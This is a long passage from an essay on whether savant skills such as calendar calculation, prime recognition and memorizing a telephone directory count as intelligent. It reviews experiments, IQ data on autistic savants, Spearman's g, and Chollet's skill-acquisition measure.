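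O'Connor and Hermelin later tested two ten-year-old boys on equivalent sets of dates four times over 18 months. Both boys used the 28-year pattern and were already as fast as the adults in the 1984 study, but neither became faster or more accurate. Heavey takes this as evidence that practice alone can't explain the skill, though the boys may have practised enough before the study began. The result is awkward for Ryle because the boys were using a rule, which looks intelligent, but their performance had stopped changing, which he associated with habit.

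Savants' memory for dates also seems to be organized. Pring, in *Memory characteristics in individuals with savant skills*, describes an experiment in which eight calendar calculators were asked to remember lists of dates without working out the weekdays. They recalled an average of 5.9 dates out of 8 when all the dates fell on the same weekday, but only 3.9 when the weekdays differed. They may have worked out the weekdays despite the instructions. Either way, they did more than store the words and numerals in front of them. Pring contrasts this with rote memory in the usual sense, a faithful but inflexible copy with little reorganization.

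Most calendar savants say little about their methods beyond remarks such as "I just do it". That is weak evidence that they use no rules. Most of us follow the grammar of our native language but would struggle to state it, and Ryle's chess player could not have recited the rules he followed.

### FC and the musical week

FC, an autistic man in his twenties, could say more about how he produced his answers. Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues (2014), in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, asked him for the weekdays of ten past and ten future dates, and he got nine right in each set. His parents knew he had been interested in calendars since he was six, but they hadn't known he could do this.

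The researchers also reversed the question, asking, for example, which months of 2007 had a Monday the fifth (February, March and November). Ten such questions had 20 correct answers in total, and FC found 16, with one mistake and three omissions.

Reversed questions are useful because an ordinary list works well in only one direction. In a telephone book, finding a name from a number takes far longer than finding a number from a name. FC's score shows that he could retrieve his knowledge of the calendar from the weekday as well as from the date. It doesn't show that he calculated, because he could have gone through the year and checked the fifth of each month. Response times might have revealed such a search, but Bouvet and colleagues report none for the calendar questions.

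*In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* (Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon, 2021) states that calendar savants can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can give the weekday of 31 July 1914. Mottron and colleagues think savants do this without an explicit algorithm, having absorbed the calendar's regularities from a limited number of examples. On this view, the savant recalls the rest of a familiar pattern from one part of it, rather than reading off a list or doing a sum.

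FC himself explained his answers in terms of music. He has absolute pitch, so he can name a note without hearing another for comparison. "I'm thinking with musical notes," he said, and showed the researchers on a piano that C was Monday, D was Tuesday and so on up to B, which was Sunday. The next C was the following Monday.

The white keys repeat after seven notes, just as the week repeats after seven days, so counting along them can give the same result as dividing by seven and keeping the remainder. For example, Sunday 28 June 1914 is B, and five white keys up is G, so five days later is a Friday. FC didn't say that he counts keys this way, and his explanation leaves out how he deals with months and years. But if he does, he has found a correct method that isn't in any calendar.

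He uses a similar method for addition, working in hours, minutes and seconds. When he added 1,728 and 2,932, he got 1 hour, 17 minutes and 40 seconds, which is 4,660 seconds. Most people would find this roundabout, but FC says it is easier. People often praise it as insight when someone sees that two systems share a structure and uses the familiar one to handle the other. Bouvet and colleagues think that FC makes such connections spontaneously, without adopting them as a strategy. Someone who calls only deliberate thought intelligent might then exclude FC's connections, but would also have to exclude much ordinary insight.

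### A savant who finds prime numbers

Timing gave a clearer result for a savant who could recognize primes, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by themselves and 1. He was an autistic young man who didn't speak, so he couldn't say how he did it. In *Factors and primes*, Hermelin and O'Connor (1990) compared him with someone with a mathematics degree. Both broke numbers into factors, picked out primes and produced new ones. The two made a similar number of mistakes and seemed to use similar strategies, but the savant was much faster.

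The obvious way to test whether a number is prime is to divide it by each prime in turn, up to the number's square root. For numbers just above 220, those primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. This method rejects 222 at once because it is even. It takes longer to reject 221, which is 13 times 17, and longest to test 223, which is prime and so not divisible by any of the six. Someone who had memorized a list of primes should instead find the primes easier than the other numbers.

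Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin (1998), in *A specific calculating ability*, used this difference to test the same savant. They measured how long mathematics students took to divide by various primes, and used those times to simulate how long a person using the division method would take on each number. They also simulated a simple search of memory. The division simulation fit both the students' times and the savant's well, but the memory simulation did not.

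Block's argument requires this sort of evidence. The researchers didn't only count right answers. They also found a pattern in the response times that would be expected from one process but not from another. They tested only a simple kind of memory search, and a more complicated one might explain the times better. But as things stand, there is good reason to think the savant was working the answers out.

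Anderson and colleagues also measured his inspection time, which is roughly how long a person needs to see something to make a very simple judgement about it, such as which of two lines is longer. He was far quicker than they expected from his IQ. This may help explain why he was so fast with primes, but it doesn't show what method he used, since a quick mind could also search a long list quickly. The result also suggests his IQ was a poor guide to at least one basic ability.

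Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, is less impressed by the feat. The largest number in the 1998 experiments was 993, so testing whether a number is prime would take at most 11 divisions, and checking the last digit replaces two of them. The savant's 1990 results would fit a method that used only 2, 3 and 5. These are fair reasons for not calling his ability mysterious, but they don't count against calling it intelligent, because the difficulty of an answer doesn't show whether he worked it out or remembered it.

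### Doubts about the famous twins

In 1985 the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a much more striking case, that of George and Charles, the calendar-calculating twins whom Horwitz had studied. Sacks met them and reported that they amused themselves by exchanging six-digit primes. He joined in with the help of a book of primes, and they were soon trading numbers of ten digits and more. He also reported that the twins couldn't do simple arithmetic and seemed not to understand division.

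If all this were true, the twins' skill would be very hard to explain. Confirming that a number is prime by dividing it by every prime up to its square root takes more than 150 divisions for numbers just under a million, and more than 1,000 for numbers above about 63 million. Memorizing the primes in advance would be no easier. Sacks thought the twins saw numbers directly, as a kind of landscape.

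Yamaguchi noticed that a list of primes up to ten digits would have, even on a modest estimate, about 50 million entries, far too many for one volume. When Yamaguchi asked about the book, Sacks answered that he no longer had it and that it might have gone up to only eight digits. Yamaguchi is inclined to believe that the twins produced six-digit primes, but thinks we can't rely on the details of Sacks's report.

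For the six-digit numbers, Yamaguchi suggests that the twins may have tried dividing by only a few dozen small primes. This would rule out the great majority of numbers that aren't prime, because most of them have a small factor. But a person who divided only by the 25 primes below 100 would be wrong about roughly a third of the six-digit numbers he announced as prime. A researcher could have looked for those mistakes, which would all be products of primes above 100. They would have been better evidence of the method than any number of correct answers.

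The twins' trouble with arithmetic doesn't rule out division either. Yamaguchi cites a calendar savant whom Howe and Smith described in 1988. Asked to subtract 1963 from 1981, he guessed 9,000 and then 3. But he could usually answer questions such as how old someone born in 1963 would be in 1981. A judge who had asked only the first question would have concluded that he couldn't subtract.

Sacks's report therefore tells us little about whether the twins' skill was intelligent. The skill might have come from a good shortcut or from a lot of memorizing, and some of the events he described may not have happened as he said.

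### A network that learned dates without arithmetic

Dennis Norris's 1990 model of calendar savants shows that there are possibilities besides a list and a calculation. Norris used an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. His first network in effect learned a list. In *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma explain that it learned the dates in its training set but failed on new ones.

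Norris then divided the problem into three stages, with a separate network for each. The first learned to match weekdays to dates within a month, the second learned how the months were related, and the third learned how the years were related. This version got more than 90 per cent of new dates right. Nearly all its mistakes were in January and February of leap years, which come before the extra day.

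The divided network gave correct answers for dates it had not been trained on, so it wasn't a lookup table. It also did no explicit arithmetic and contained no statement of the calendar's rules. If savants learn in a similar way, they could be poor at sums and unable to explain how they get their answers, yet still know much more than a list of memorized dates. We can't tell from the model whether they do.

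Norris remarked that his network had succeeded only because of human help. This affects who deserves the credit, because Block attributed his machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers, and a person had done an important part of the work here too. But the help turned out to be unnecessary. Weijters and colleagues trained single networks on a fifth of the dates from 1950 to 1999 and tested them on others. An ordinary network got 28.8 per cent of the new dates wrong. A standard technique for discouraging large connection strengths reduced the errors to about the level of Norris's divided model, and the researchers' own training method reduced them further.

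The researchers then looked inside the network for a simple intermediate step. They had found one in a network trained on a different task, but they found nothing as simple for dates. This is a practical difficulty for Block's view. The researchers could inspect every connection in the network and still couldn't explain in plain terms how it got from a date to a weekday, and they would have had much less evidence to work with if they had studied a savant.

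### Testing how the phone-book man remembers

A real telephone directory has fewer regularities than the calendar, but a savant might still organize it. O'Connor and Hermelin studied six autistic people who knew their local bus routes in great detail. Heavey reports that the six learned pairs of buses more easily when both buses shared a garage. Their memory for other things was no better than that of people with the same diagnosis and similar IQs. The phone-book man might similarly group his entries by street or exchange, which would show that he had thought about the list, or at least that it had become sorted in his memory.

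A researcher could learn more by printing a directory in which half the pages have random numbers and the other half have numbers whose last two digits follow a rule based on the address. If the man learned the pages with the rule faster, and could supply the last two digits for a household he had never read about, he would be doing what the calendar savants did with 2012. If he learned both kinds of page equally well, he might have missed the rule, or his memory might be so good that he didn't need it. Telling him that a rule exists and giving him a new page would help to separate those explanations.

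Another useful test would be to give him a number and ask whose it is. He might know at once, or he might have to go through the names alphabetically until he reached the right one. If he has to go through the names, he should take longer to identify Young's number than Adams's.

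## Measuring the savant's other abilities

Even a complete account of how the phone-book man remembers numbers wouldn't tell us what else he can or can't do. *Savant syndrome* (Young, 1995) cites a 1970 report of a real savant who did something similar on a smaller scale. She could recite the first three pages of the Boston telephone directory, which her father had read to her when she was seven. Her recital doesn't show whether she could follow a story or count her change, and most people would want to know that before calling her intelligent. Psychologists usually try to find out with IQ tests, which they have been giving to savants for decades.

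### Why a general factor allows exceptions

Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general factor, g, accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. In the simplest version of his theory, a person's score on a test is their g multiplied by the test's "loading", plus a part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 would correlate at 0.48. An IQ score combines scores from many tests, so the specific parts largely cancel out and the total serves as an estimate of g.

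Savants with a low IQ don't refute the existence of g, because a correlation describes a population and individuals can depart from it a long way. Suppose musical skill correlates at 0.5 with IQ, and both follow a bell curve. People with an IQ of 70, two standard deviations below average, would on average be one standard deviation below average in music. About one in eight of them would still be more musical than the typical person, and about one in 3,800 would be in the top 2.3 per cent of the population. If the correlation were 0.8, those figures would fall to about one in 260 and one in a billion. Savants would therefore be very surprising if g accounted for nearly all of the variation in a skill.

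Real savants are rare among people with intellectual disabilities. *The idiot savant* (Hermelin and O'Connor, 1983) cites a survey of Americans in residential care in which about one in 1,700 (0.06 per cent) had a special skill. This figure can't be compared directly with the musical example, because the survey covered many skills and many of the residents would have had IQs well below 70. Among autistic people, the usual estimate is one in ten. Many of these savants' skills are modest, but the difference is large enough to suggest that autism affects how abilities go together, and that savants aren't only the chance exceptions expected in any population.

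### What savants score

Hermelin and O'Connor found their first 12 savants in hospitals for people with intellectual disabilities. All but one were men, and their ages ranged from 18 to 35. Five were calendar calculators, two multiplied large numbers, two were artists and one was a pianist. Another wrote poetic prose, and the last could talk fluently about nuclear power plants and the case for bilateral disarmament, but couldn't or wouldn't talk about anything else. Their IQs, mostly from the Wechsler tests, ranged from 30 to 75. Ten of the 12 performed at a level that people of normal intelligence don't usually reach.

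These scores show that someone with a very low IQ can have an impressive skill. They can't show that savants in general have low IQs, because Hermelin and O'Connor looked for savants in places where nearly everyone had a low IQ. In the first results from other tests, the savants' reaction times were about as slow as their IQs would predict, and they could not repeat unusually long strings of digits.

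Young wrote to institutions for autistic and disabled people across Australia and the United States, and contacted eight savants already described in the literature. She visited 56 people and analysed results for 51 of them. These 51 were aged 6 to 53, and 41 had a diagnosis of autism. Half had been recruited for their memory and the rest mainly for music, calendar calculation or art. She gave them about five hours of tests covering intelligence, memory, reading and creativity.

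Young used Treffert's three levels of skill. She judged 12 people to be "prodigious", meaning their skill would be exceptional in anyone, and 20 to be "talented", meaning it was well above what their general level would predict. The other 19 had only splinter skills, and she did not count them as savants. The table gives some of the average scores. The population average is 100 for the first three rows and 10 for the others.

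| | Prodigious | Talented | Splinter skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wechsler full-scale IQ | 84.5 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| Raven's Progressive Matrices | 86.0 | 74.7 | 78.0 |
| General memory (aged 16 and over) | 81.4 | 71.1 | 56.8 |
| Block Design | 10.2 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Digit Span | 10.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Vocabulary | 6.3 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Comprehension | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The last four rows are subtests of the Wechsler test. In Block Design, a person copies a pattern with coloured blocks, and in Digit Span they repeat strings of digits. In Comprehension, they answer questions about everyday life, such as why people need certain laws or what to do in an emergency. The prodigious savants were average at the first two and about two standard deviations below average at Comprehension. A full-scale IQ of 84.5 falls between these results and describes neither well.

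Even the prodigious group had below-average memory scores overall. This is the most surprising result, because people often assume that savants have extraordinary memories in general. Nine calendar calculators, whom Young studied in more detail, mostly did badly at recalling a short story but were much better at learning pairs of items. Three learned all six figure-colour pairs after seeing them once. A telephone directory is also a list of pairs, so the phone-book man might do very well at learning pairs and still fail to recall the story.

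In 2009, Patricia Howlin and colleagues looked for special skills in 137 autistic people, with an average age of 24, rather than starting with known savants. They counted a savant skill if parents described an ability that was outstanding both for that person and by the standards of the general population. They also looked for exceptional subtest scores, which had to be at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above the person's own average. Sixteen people had only a savant skill, 15 had only an exceptional score, most often on Block Design, and eight had both. Nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 had a savant skill. Hermelin and O'Connor's cases suggest that some people below that level do, but they seem to be rare.

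More recent samples include many people with ordinary IQs. Jelenic and Mottron (2013), in *Savant Skills in a Large Autistic Sample*, used a standard interview with parents to look for savant skills in 238 autistic people, and had Wechsler and Raven's scores for 119 of them. The 93 with reported savant skills had an average Wechsler IQ of 91.8, and the others averaged 80. The interview's criteria are evidently broad, since 61 per cent of the full sample qualified. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, used questions from the same interview to sort 2,744 autistic children, and only 26 per cent qualified.

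In *Savant Syndrome*, Treffert (2013) puts most savants' IQs between 50 and 70 but knows of some at 125 or higher. According to Bennett's (2012) *An Investigation into the Clinical and Cognitive Correlates of Savant Skills*, reports of outstanding talents in intellectually able autistic people led researchers to reconsider the link between savant skills and intellectual impairment and adjust their definitions. A judge therefore can't infer the phone-book man's IQ from the fact that he is a savant.

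### Separate intelligences or separate parts

Gardner used savants as evidence for his theory that people have several separate intelligences. He argued that if someone can play Mozart but can't hold a conversation, music and language must depend on separate systems. He then had to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Young reports that he attributed this to skill at taking tests, such as working well under pressure. Treffert also considers savants strong evidence for multiple intelligences, and thinks an IQ score measures only one of them.

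Savants show that some abilities can be strong when others are weak. It doesn't follow that each ability is an *intelligence*, or that the abilities have nothing in common. Several abilities may still depend on a shared factor even if one doesn't. Hermelin and O'Connor took a similar position in their later work. They accepted that general intelligence exists and influences how a skill develops, but held that savants also rely on abilities that don't depend on it.

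Young's results support some role for general ability. She ranked all 51 people by how remarkable their skill was, and those with higher IQs tended to rank higher. After she allowed for age, the correlation was 0.50 for the adult Wechsler test, 0.37 for the children's version and 0.60 for Raven's. But comparing a pianist with a calendar calculator is hard, and Young had met everyone she ranked. Her colleague Ted Nettelbeck ranked 31 of them separately, mostly from videos, and his ranking agreed closely with hers (a correlation of 0.89), but he might have shared her idea of what makes a skill remarkable.

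Leon Miller (1999), in a review also called *The savant syndrome*, found that savants usually score in the normal range on at least some parts of an IQ test. The prodigious group's scores on Block Design and Digit Span fit this pattern. A savant may combine several normal abilities with a strong interest and years of practice, which is less mysterious than a mind that does one thing superbly and everything else badly.

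In *Intelligence and savant syndrome*, Nettelbeck and Young (1996) say that savant performance combines a long-term memory that works well but has a narrow focus with a specific aptitude, such as absolute pitch in a musician. They reject Gardner's theory because it disregards the evidence for a general factor. But they also reject Philip Vernon's older theory, which places g at the top of a hierarchy of narrower abilities, because they think it can't accommodate such high skill in people with low general intelligence.

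In 1992, Mike Anderson, who later tested the savant who recognized primes, proposed a theory that keeps g but leaves room for savants. In this theory, people gain knowledge partly by thinking, and the speed of a basic processing mechanism limits how much they can think through. Differences in this speed produce the differences in g. People also have modules for tasks such as seeing, understanding language and working out what others believe, and these don't depend on that speed. Some modules are present from the start. Others, as Young explains the theory, include storing and retrieving memories and anything that practice has made automatic.

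On this theory, someone with slow processing and a sound module could have a low IQ and a striking skill. The slow reaction times of Hermelin and O'Connor's savants fit this pattern. Someone with fast processing and a damaged module would do badly on tests that rely on the module but reason well otherwise. The prime-finding savant's quick inspection time suggests he was closer to this second kind.

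Young thought two of her results were hard to reconcile with Anderson's theory. If modules work independently of general processing, neither IQ nor speed should predict how good a savant becomes, but both did in her sample. The speed result is weaker because she measured inspection time in only 23 people, ten of them savants by her own criteria, and the correlation among those ten wasn't statistically significant. Anderson could also reply that a module may be enough to start a skill, while thinking helps extend it. Nettelbeck and Young suggest combining his theory with Douglas Detterman's, in which g comes from several connected processes instead of a single mechanism.

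Nettelbeck and Young also conclude that savant skills "are not intelligent". According to Young's thesis, this is because the skills mostly follow rules, are rigid, and lack creativity and insight. All nine calendar calculators, including one man who had sold paintings throughout the United States, showed little flexibility on a test of creative thinking.

Treffert used to agree that savants weren't very creative, but he changed his mind after watching some of them for years. He describes Leslie Lemke, a blind pianist, who listened to a girl play "Mississippi Hot Dog" at a concert in 1989, repeated it exactly, then improvised on it for five minutes. He also cites a 1987 experiment in which five musical savants with an average IQ of 59 did better on tests of musical inventiveness than six other children with two years of lessons. Those six had not been taught to compose or improvise, so the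 comparison doesn't show that savants are unusually creative, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that they can only copy.

Another of Young's arguments depends less on creativity. She observes that savants can have a good memory for separate facts despite low general ability, and infers that this kind of memory isn't one of the processes that make behaviour intelligent. Gardner starts from much the same observation and infers that there is more than one intelligence. Neither inference follows from the observation alone. If "intelligent" means "dependent on g", no skill independent of g can count as intelligent, whatever the savant does with it. If every ability that can remain when others are impaired counts as an intelligence, new savant skills will keep adding to the number of intelligences. Gardner's requirement that a culture value the ability limits that number, but it doesn't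 help decide whether g exists.

### Scores that depend on the test

Both sides rely on the IQ scores being roughly right, but there are several reasons to doubt this for savants. One is the floor effect, which occurs when a person can't do even the easiest questions, so the score shows only that their ability is somewhere below the bottom of the scale. The lowest score on a Wechsler subtest is 1, three standard deviations below average, and two people who both score 1 may differ a great deal. One of Young's calendar calculators has a general memory score recorded as "below 50". An average that includes such a score is partly a guess, and a profile with several scores at the floor can look flat even if the person's abilities vary.

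Some savants are missing from the test results. One of the 12 savants Hermelin and O'Connor studied could not be tested by standard methods. Two blind musicians could not complete Young's tests, and a man with exceptional mathematical and calendar skills chose not to take most of them. Young considered all three prodigious, but her averages for prodigious savants cover only 12 others, so nobody can tell whether including the three would have raised or lowered the averages.

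Many tests also depend on speech. *Numbers and Letters* (Pring and Hermelin, 2002) describes Peter, an autistic calendar calculator who can work out the square roots of two-digit numbers but can't understand sums presented as everyday problems. The Wechsler arithmetic subtest consists of such problems, so a low score would be weak evidence that he is bad at arithmetic. On the Wechsler test, he scored 4 for vocabulary and 3 for comprehension but 10 for Block Design. His IQ was 78 on a separate vocabulary test and 108 on Raven's Progressive Matrices.

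In Raven's test, a person looks at a set of patterns with one missing and chooses the piece that completes it. The test needs almost no spoken instructions, yet in the general population it is one of the best single measures of g. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* draws a comparison with hearing-impaired children, who score in the average range on Raven's but in the range for intellectual disability on the Wechsler verbal scale. Few people would conclude that these children lack intelligence, because their hearing impairment is an obvious reason for them to find the verbal questions hard.

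Michelle Dawson and colleagues argued in 2007 that psychologists had made this mistake about autism. They gave both tests to 38 autistic children, who averaged the 26th percentile on the Wechsler test and the 56th on Raven's, a difference of about 12 IQ points for someone near the middle of the range. A few children scored more than 70 percentile points higher on Raven's, while non-autistic children did about equally well on both tests. In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II*, Soulières, Dawson and colleagues (2011) then found an advantage on Raven's in people with Asperger syndrome, whose best Wechsler results tend to be verbal, so poor speech can't easily explain their advantage.

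In 2009, Sven Bölte and colleagues compared Raven's and Wechsler scores in 48 autistic people and found a much smaller gap, which appeared only among those with Wechsler IQs below 85. Young's results, from before the debate began, also show little average difference. About four-fifths of her sample were autistic, but the average scores on the two tests differed by less than four points in each of her three groups. The gap still varied widely between individuals, and one person scored 108 on the Wechsler test and 138 on Raven's. It therefore seems to be real for some autistic people, but its average size depends heavily on who takes the tests.

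A savant's scores can differ widely even between tests that don't require speech. Young mentions that the prime-finding savant had an IQ of 128 on Raven's but 70 on the Columbia Mental Maturity Scale, in which a person points to the drawing that doesn't belong with the others. The Columbia scale requires some knowledge of what ordinary objects have in common, which may have been his difficulty.

Jelenic and Mottron argue that Raven's predicts savant skills better than the Wechsler test does. Half of the ten people with very low Raven's scores had such skills, against 81 per cent of everyone else, a statistically significant difference. Among the 19 people with Wechsler IQs below 70, 63 per cent had them, against 81 per cent of the rest, which was not a significant difference. The low-scoring groups were so small that one or two different answers from parents could have changed the result.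 Savants also did better than non-savants on both tests, so a savant whose Wechsler IQ seems unfairly low will not necessarily do better on Raven's.

The meaning of a high score is also uncertain. Many researchers have attributed autistic people's success at Block Design to a weakness in seeing whole patterns, which makes the parts easier to see. *Abstract Spatial Reasoning as an Autistic Strength* raises two objections. Autistic people still excel when the task is reversed and they must match a pattern divided into parts to a whole one. Block Design also correlates strongly with general intelligence, which suggests that it requires complex problem solving. *Functional Alterations in Neural Substrates of Geometric Reasoning* makes a similar point about Raven's, which is hard to do well on by noticing details alone.

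These are good reasons not to dismiss the scores, but the correlations with general intelligence come mostly from people who aren't autistic. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* compared how scores on several visual and auditory tasks correlated in autistic and non-autistic people. In the autistic group, the scores were related in a way that intelligence scores didn't explain, which may reflect a separate perceptual factor, or "p". If so, a high score on a visual test may be weaker evidence of general intelligence in an autistic person than in a non-autistic person.

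### An intelligent skill and an intelligent person

"This skill is intelligent" and "this person is intelligent" are different claims, and IQ scores mainly bear on the second. A good set of tests samples many abilities, so it gives some idea of how a person will cope with problems outside the skill, but it can't show how they perform the skill itself. A physicist with an IQ of 150 could learn a page of the directory by repetition alone, while someone with an IQ of 65 could notice that neighbouring houses have similar numbers and use this to remember them. The second person would have done the task more intelligently, even though the physicist is probably more intelligent overall.

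DB, one of Young's calendar calculators, shows how different the two kinds of evidence can be. He worked in a dairy, lived in a group home, and had a full-scale IQ of 65, with poor scores on every Wechsler subtest. When Young tested him on 72 dates, he got 29 of the 31 between 1992 and 2099 right, but none of the 41 outside those years. He owned a perpetual calendar, and such calendars usually run from 1901 to 2100. His failure outside that range suggests that he relied on knowing the calendar, since arithmetic would have worked for other centuries too. The date test provides evidence about his skill that his IQ could not, and the results would mean the same if his IQ were 120.

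If subtests showed that the phone-book man learned new pairs of words and pictures quickly, his memory for the directory would look like one use of a broader ability. If he could learn only names with telephone numbers, it would look more like the result of long practice. Neither result would show whether he had a good reason to learn the directory.

The scores would be most useful for finding out whether he neglects other things because he can't do them. A judge could give him Raven's test and some practical tasks that need little speech, with as much time as he wanted. If he did badly on all of them, it would be unfair to blame him for choosing the telephone book over things he had never been able to do.

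## Testing how well new skills are learned

Someone may fail a practical task because he has never practised it, or excel because he has done little else for twenty years. An IQ score doesn't show how much practice went into it. Another approach is to give people the same lessons in something new and compare how much they learn.

The most detailed version of this idea comes from AI research. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, not as the skills themselves. He was dissatisfied with judging programs by how well they play games, because developers can raise a program's score at one game by building in more knowledge or supplying more examples, without making it any better at learning another. Like Block, he credits the programmer for a ready-made solution, and he thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and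 paper used to write down a proof.

In people, though, Chollet accepts skill as evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so he argues that when someone plays it well, "we can safely assume that this person is intelligent", because they must have used a general ability that could have given them many other skills. This assumption is harder to apply to savants. The pianist S, whose measured IQ was 67, also had to learn his music, but few people would infer that he could have learned accountancy just as well.

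### Chollet's formula

In Chollet's formula, each task contributes the following amount to a learner's intelligence:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The learner's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. The judge decides how much each task counts and what skill level is required. When several courses of lessons are possible, Chollet weights each by its probability and counts only those that bring the learner up to the required level. A learner who would reach that level only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

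The other terms compare amounts of information, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, H(S) is its length, and H(S given K) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from some knowledge K.

| Term | What it measures | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | The share of the solution that the learner has before the first lesson | [H(S) − H(S given the learner at the start)] ÷ H(S) |
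| Experience | The relevant information in each lesson that is new to the learner, added up over all the lessons | Sum of [H(S given the learner so far) − H(S given the learner so far and this lesson)] ÷ H(S) |
| Generalization difficulty | The share of the solution that is still missing after combining what the learner knew at the start with the shortest program that gets everything in the lessons right | H(S given that program and the learner at the start) ÷ H(S) |

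Information counts as new until the learner absorbs it, so a fact that wasn't learned the first time counts again when it is repeated. Generalization difficulty is 0 when the simplest method that works in the lessons also works in the test. It is higher when the test requires something that method leaves out.

Suppose two people learn to name the weekday for a given date, and both reach 90 per cent accuracy on dates they haven't practised. Both knew a fifth of what they needed at the start, so their priors are 0.2. Each of ten different lessons contains another 0.08 of the solution. One person absorbs each lesson the first time, but the other has to sit through each one ten times. Let the generalization difficulty be 0.5, and set value times skill to 1, since it is the same for both.

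| Learner | Lessons needed | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.06 |
| Already knows the calendar | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The quick learner scores about eight times as high as the slow one, although their answers are indistinguishable. If the quick learner stayed for all 100 lessons, the score would be the same, because the last 90 contained nothing new. The third person answers just as well but scores 0, because they had nothing left to learn.

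The phone-book man also scores 0, for a different reason. If the numbers follow no rule, a fair test can include only entries he has read, and a program that gets those entries right already solves the whole task. The generalization difficulty is therefore 0, and so is his score, whether he needed a thousand readings or one. This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's verbal definition. A man who learned a directory in one reading would have acquired a skill with extraordinary efficiency, and Chollet says his definition covers memory. But he also restricts intelligence to tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation, and a fixed list involves neither. Under the formula, the man's memory can count toward his intelligence only by helping him learn other things.

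### Teaching savants a new skill

*Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, by James Hughes and colleagues, reports the most direct test of how savants learn. The researchers taught calendar calculation to 13 autistic savants, 10 autistic people without savant skills, and 35 controls who were neither autistic nor savants. The savants reported skills such as mathematics, memory and absolute pitch, but none could already do calendar calculation. The three groups did equally well on a preliminary test of mental arithmetic, averaging about 19 out of 20.

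The online training lasted about 35 minutes and had three tutorials, which covered only the year 2015. The first taught which months start on the same weekday. The second gave sequences of months, such as March, June and September, in which each month starts one weekday later than the one before. The third taught that the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month share a weekday. After each tutorial, participants had two minutes to memorize the material without writing anything down and then answered practice questions.

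The final test had 40 dates. Half of them came straight after a date with the same answer in a matching month, so anyone who had learned the first rule could reuse the previous answer. With all groups combined, people answered these dates faster and more accurately, which suggests that they were using what they had learned.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time on the harder dates |
|---|---|---|
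| Autistic savants | 74% | 17.8 seconds |
| Other autistic participants | 58% | 12.1 seconds |
| Controls | 77% | 12.1 seconds |

Someone guessing would have scored about 14 per cent. The savants were no more accurate than the controls, and no difference in accuracy between the groups was statistically significant. With only ten people in the lowest-scoring group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

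The savants did answer more slowly, taking over five seconds longer than either of the other groups on the harder dates and also taking longer than the controls on the easier ones. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers. The savants could also have found the task harder, but the researchers think this less likely because they had been just as quick at mental arithmetic. Nobody recorded whether the savants checked their answers, and all three groups described similar strategies afterwards.

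A larger questionnaire study by the same researchers, with 44 autistic savants and 36 other autistic people, gives some support to the checking explanation. The savants reported more worry and more need to get things "just right", such as taking a long time to dress. They also reported more sensitivity to sights and sounds and more interest in systems and technical details. Their social skills were no worse, which counts against Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital's proposal that savants find time to practise because they pay less attention to other people.

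Hughes and colleagues conclude that savants practise obsessively and that their skills grow out of the practice. The teaching experiment fits this conclusion, since a general gift for picking up rules should have given the savants an advantage from the start. Mottron's theory that savants are unusually good at detecting regularities also predicted this advantage, but the tutorials told people the regularities, so the experiment didn't test how well they detect them. A test of the theory would show people a few hundred dates with their weekdays and leave them to find the pattern. The questionnaires also can't show whether a wish to get things right leads to a skill or whether years of perfecting a skill make people fussier.

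The experiment gives even less information about interest. The three groups enjoyed the lessons about equally, but the researchers had chosen the subject. A savant who spends every evening on bus timetables might learn a new timetable remarkably fast but be ordinary at calendars.

The participants identified themselves as savants, and the researchers invited only people able to manage an online study independently, so the results may not apply to savants with a low IQ. The researchers also excluded nine people for not engaging with the task, including six who scored below chance. This is a sensible precaution in an online study, but it could also have removed some of the people who learned least.

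Still, the controls reached about three-quarters accuracy in little over half an hour. They could handle only one year and took over ten seconds per date, far short of savants who cover centuries. But if ordinary people can learn that much in one sitting, a savant's skill after years of practice is weaker evidence of unusual learning ability than it first appears.

### Whether savants need practice at all

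Some researchers think savant skills owe little to practice. Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, argues that savants have unusual access to raw detail because they fail to suppress information that everyone's brain contains. He points to reports that the skills often appear between ages five and eight without training and improve little with practice. He also cites people who suddenly became skilled at art or music after injuring their brain or developing dementia.

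Snyder has tried to produce savant-like skills by using magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the left temporal lobe. In one experiment, 12 people estimated the number of items, between 50 and 150, shown on a screen for a second and a half. Ten were more accurate immediately after the pulses, and eight of them were less accurate again an hour later. None of the eight showed the same rise and fall after a sham treatment. In another experiment, the pulses changed how four of 11 people drew animals and faces.

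These are small studies of temporary changes, and Snyder says that independent researchers need to repeat them. Judging numbers of dots is also very different from naming weekdays. The prime-finding savant's response times fit step-by-step division, which doesn't look like reading off an existing answer. But Hughes and colleagues' results don't refute Snyder, because he never claimed that savants would be good at learning rules from a tutorial.

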